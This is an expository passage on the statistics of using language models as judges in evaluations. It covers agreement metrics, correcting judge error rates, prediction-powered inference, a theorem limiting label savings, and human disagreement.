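*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used pi to compare eleven language models and two text-matching rules as judges. The judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which people almost always agree (their pi was 0.96). Llama-3-8B agreed with the human marker on more than 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave a model a score more than 10 points from the human score. For judges with a pi above 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points.

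*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low, because the judge's errors may all go the same way. In the trivia test, most judges tended to mark answers "correct" when uncertain, while JudgeLM, the only fine-tuned judge, tended to mark them "incorrect".

A judge with a low pi can still rank models well if it makes similar errors on all of them. One text-matching rule passed any answer that contained the reference answer. Its pi was 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking.

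A judge can also rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80% of a set of questions with two possible answers each, and marks other models against its own answers. Two newer models get the same questions right plus some others, for true scores of 85% and 90%. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, even if both are wrong. It therefore gives the first model 95% (80% both right, 15% both wrong) and the second 90% (80% both right, 10% both wrong). Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge always reverses the ranking in this situation.

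A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily give more information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test called ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores separated only three levels of quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so the difference between a 7 and a 9 from such a judge may mean nothing.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra can correct its scores. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of right answers that the judge passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it passes. If a model's true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will pass

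$$\text{observed} = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, an observed pass rate of 70% means that (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 67% of the answers are right. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 60 of the 67 right ones and 10 of the 33 wrong ones, which gives the observed 70.

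The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But with the same judge, a model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. A true gap of 55 points shrinks to 33, so uncorrected scores make weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

The error rates themselves come from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If people label $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, and the judge has marked so many answers that the observed rate is practically exact, the variance of the corrected rate is

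$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

In the example, the corrected pass rate is 67%. With error rates measured from 200 labels on a random sample of the model's answers, its 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either side. The same labels also give a direct estimate of the pass rate, with an interval of only 6.5 points either side. For a single model, the correction is therefore less precise than ignoring the judge and using the labels alone. It becomes worthwhile when the developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them for many models.

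### Why error rates may not carry over

Reusing the error rates assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Suppose a new model also has an observed rate of 70%, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the FPR is 0.40 instead of 0.30. Its true rate is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. With the old error rates, the developer would report 67% and conclude that the two models are equally good. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that stronger models' answers are often harder to judge, so such a change is plausible.

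Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | One set of error rates for both models | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
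| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

Sharing one set of error rates across models made every estimate worse than no correction. In biology, it placed the better model far behind the other, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges could barely distinguish Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. For Mistral Large, TPR minus FPR was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, a slight error in the rates becomes a large error in the result. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left the biology intervals too wide to be useful, with Mistral Large's running from −63.5 to +52.8.

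Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR minus FPR differs between the models before sharing rates. This check requires labels for each model, so sharing rates saves less labeling. The check also isn't sufficient, because in mathematics there was no clear difference and the shared correction still went wrong.

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the same correction stays valid even if the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test set. This is true as long as right answers are equally hard to judge in both sets, and wrong answers are too. Fiedler's biology results show the correction failing when this condition isn't met.

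Collecting more verdicts can't replace the missing labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for comparisons between answers, using a standard model in which the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards that feature. Adding $\delta x$ to every answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. A judge biased towards length therefore gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge of answers that improve with length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

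A small number of trusted labels can help interpret a judge's scores. It also helps to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that length changes while quality stays fixed. In pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version every time, although it marked answers down for obvious padding.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the problem of reuse by starting from human labels on the model being tested. People label a small random sample of its answers, and the judge marks both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

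$$\hat\theta = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{large}} - \bar{j}_{\text{small}})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the human pass rate on the small sample, $\bar{j}_{\text{small}}$ and $\bar{j}_{\text{large}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the two samples, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

Suppose people pass 66% of 200 answers, while the judge passes 73% of the same 200 and 70% of 10,000 others. The judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 answers happened to be slightly better than average, so the estimate of how many answers people would pass overall should be lower than 66%. Multiplying the judge's 3-point difference by a weight of 0.63, which is about the best value for the error rates in the earlier example, and subtracting the result from 66% gives an estimate of 64%.

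The judge's bias affects both of its pass rates equally, so it cancels out on average. If the judge is useless, its scores get a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the earlier example, this method narrows the interval from 6.5 points either side to about 5.1, the same as having about 320 human labels instead of 200.

In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, a version of this method estimated differences of −0.9 and −0.8, close to the true +0.3. In biology, its estimates of +14.9 and +13.7 had the right sign but were far above the true +4.8, so even this method is unreliable with a very poor judge and few labels.

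Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. In their notation a "positive" is a failed answer, so TPR is the share of failures that the judge catches. They look for the values that make the data most likely, by maximizing

$$\ell = \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log p_{ab} + \tilde n_1 \log P + \tilde n_0 \log(1-P)$$

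Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of answers that a person labelled $a$ and the judge labelled $b$, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ab}$ is the probability of that combination. The failure rate is now $\theta$. The probability that an answer is a failure and the judge flags it is $p_{11} = \theta\,\text{TPR}$, and the probability that an answer is good but the judge flags it is $p_{01} = (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}$. Their sum, $P$, is the probability that the judge flags an answer. The counts $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ come from answers that only the judge has labelled.

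Without further constraints, this works about as well as prediction-powered inference when there are many labels. Shen and colleagues add a new constraint on the judge's error rates. They calculate a range for TPR and one for FPR, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value given the human labels, and allow only estimates inside those ranges. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, for instance, the estimated TPR must lie between about 0.67 and 0.87. This prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce, but it introduces some bias if the true rate lies outside the range.

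The method was tested on a small model's mistakes in detecting toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best competing methods, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few.

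The method assumes that both sets of answers are random samples from the same model and that every answer either passes or fails. The mathematical analysis covers only constraints that fix TPR and FPR at single values, not the ranges used in practice. It shows that an error in FPR does the most harm when failures are rare. If 5% of answers fail, an error in FPR has 19 times the effect of an equal error in TPR.

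### The limit on saving labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any such method could save. Their main result is that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The assumptions are as follows:

- Each answer has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge gives a 0 or a 1.
- People label a random sample of $n$ answers from the model being tested, and the judge marks those and any number of others.
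- The estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, so it can't rely on rates measured elsewhere.
- The judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own pass rate $b$.

The proof has two steps. The first finds the best possible estimate. Three numbers describe the situation completely: $b$ and the judge's two error rates. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can have, and the bound turns out to equal the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight. No other unbiased method can beat it. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can make $n$ labels worth at most

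$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores.

The second step shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Let $r$ be the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict. The uncertainty left after seeing the verdict is the average of $r(1-r)$, so

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{b(1-b)}$$

If the judge's agreement is at most $b$, the average of $r(1-r)$ is at least $(1-b)/2$, so $\rho^2 \le 1 - 1/(2b)$, which is never more than one half. Combined with the judge's scores, the labels therefore give at most the precision of $2b$ times as many labels alone.

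For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the true score on 90 of the 100, the best case for the developer is that the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and wrongly flags 10 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, but a flagged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge narrows down where the failures are, but people still have to find out how many there are. In this case, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate the model's accuracy by a factor of 1.8.

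The theorem matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge, and for tests where failures are rare. If a model behaves safely 99% of the time, the limit applies to every judge with agreement of 99% or less. If a judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many errors as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a fifth of the model's errors could make each label worth at most ten.

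Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the savings factor exceeded two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two for all six models, even though GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time and the theorem's condition is not guaranteed to hold there. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased savings somewhat, as did splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects, but the factor did not exceed two in any subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models. These models are old now, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

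The assumption that the error rates are unknown is essential. Shen and colleagues show that if TPR and FPR were known exactly, the variance would fall by a factor of $1 + (N/n)\rho^2$, where $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked. This factor has no upper limit, and it is about 20 in the earlier example with 200 labels and 10,000 further verdicts. The human labels serve mainly to show how the judge errs on this particular model, which is also why it is so tempting to reuse old error rates.

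### Can code checks and human rubrics get round the limit?

The theorem applies to any cheap score that meets its condition, whether the score comes from a language model, a program or an untrained person. Code checks and rubrics can make a judge accurate enough that the condition no longer holds.

In the NSVIF experiment on writing instructions, the numbers of good answers rejected and bad answers accepted are enough to calculate $1/(1-\rho^2)$, the upper limit on how many labels each human label can count for when combined with the judge's scores. With GPT-4.1 as an ordinary prompted judge, the limit is 1.1. Checking the constraints separately without code raises it to 1.9, and adding code raises it to 5.3.

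That test had an unusually large share of constraints that code can check. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), it would be extremely hard to write a program to assess answers to most MT-Bench questions, because the questions are open-ended and have no reference answers. When code can check only part of an answer, the judge's errors on the rest still limit the saving.

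Human-written rubrics add a different kind of information, because an expert has already worked out what a good answer needs. On RubricBench's difficult pairs, they raised most judges from below 60% accuracy to over 80%. If each of two models wins half the comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, a human label combined with the judge's scores is worth 1.04 human labels without them at 60% accuracy, and 1.96 at 85%. Even human-written rubrics therefore only about double the value of each label on these pairs.

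The rubrics also take expert time to write, which the theorem doesn't include. Unlike a label, which applies to one answer, a rubric can be reused for every answer to the same instruction. Writing one is therefore more worthwhile for a fixed test that a developer will run on dozens of models than for a stream of new user requests.

### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't disagree or that some fixed procedure has settled the disagreement. This is reasonable for a word limit or a trivia question, but there may be no single right verdict on which of two condolence letters is better.

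When people disagree about which answer is better, a model's win rate can depend on how the developer settles the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A's answer to model B's on every question. If the developer takes a majority vote of many people on each question, A wins 100% of the time. If one randomly chosen person labels each question, A wins about 60% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often a majority prefers A, and the second measures how often an individual does. Correcting for the judge's errors therefore can't determine which figure to use.

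Disagreement between people also changes what a judge's agreement rate means. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* reports that in the 2023 MT-Bench work, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But a judge can match the human rate without judging as well as a person. In the 60/40 example, two random people agree on 52% of questions, while a judge that always picks A without reading the answers agrees with a random person on 60%.

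The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for a preference collection on which two people agree 66% of the time. If opinion were divided in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 78 to 22. Even a judge that always gave the majority verdict would then match a randomly chosen person only about 78% of the time. Agreement of 75% might therefore be excellent on such data, though it would be poor on trivia questions.

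When people disagree, prediction-powered inference can still estimate how often a randomly chosen person would prefer one model, provided the labellers are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. But the judge saves fewer labels, because its verdict can't predict which model a particular person will prefer. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of the same model on every question, the judge's verdicts save no labels. Removing the divisive cases makes a judge look more useful than it is on the full set of questions. Dorner and colleagues took a majority vote of the experts and dropped ties in their MT-Bench analysis, so the savings they report there may be slightly optimistic.

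Whether something counts as a bias can also depend on who supplies the labels. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, correcting judges for a preference for length helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but hurt on SummEval and Nectar. They suggest that quality and length are correlated in the latter two datasets, so the correction also removes score differences that reflect real quality. If one group of users wants thorough answers and another wants brief ones, a single corrected score will misrepresent the preferences of at least one group. A developer who keeps each person's label, and not just the majority verdict, can measure the judge's error rates for each group.
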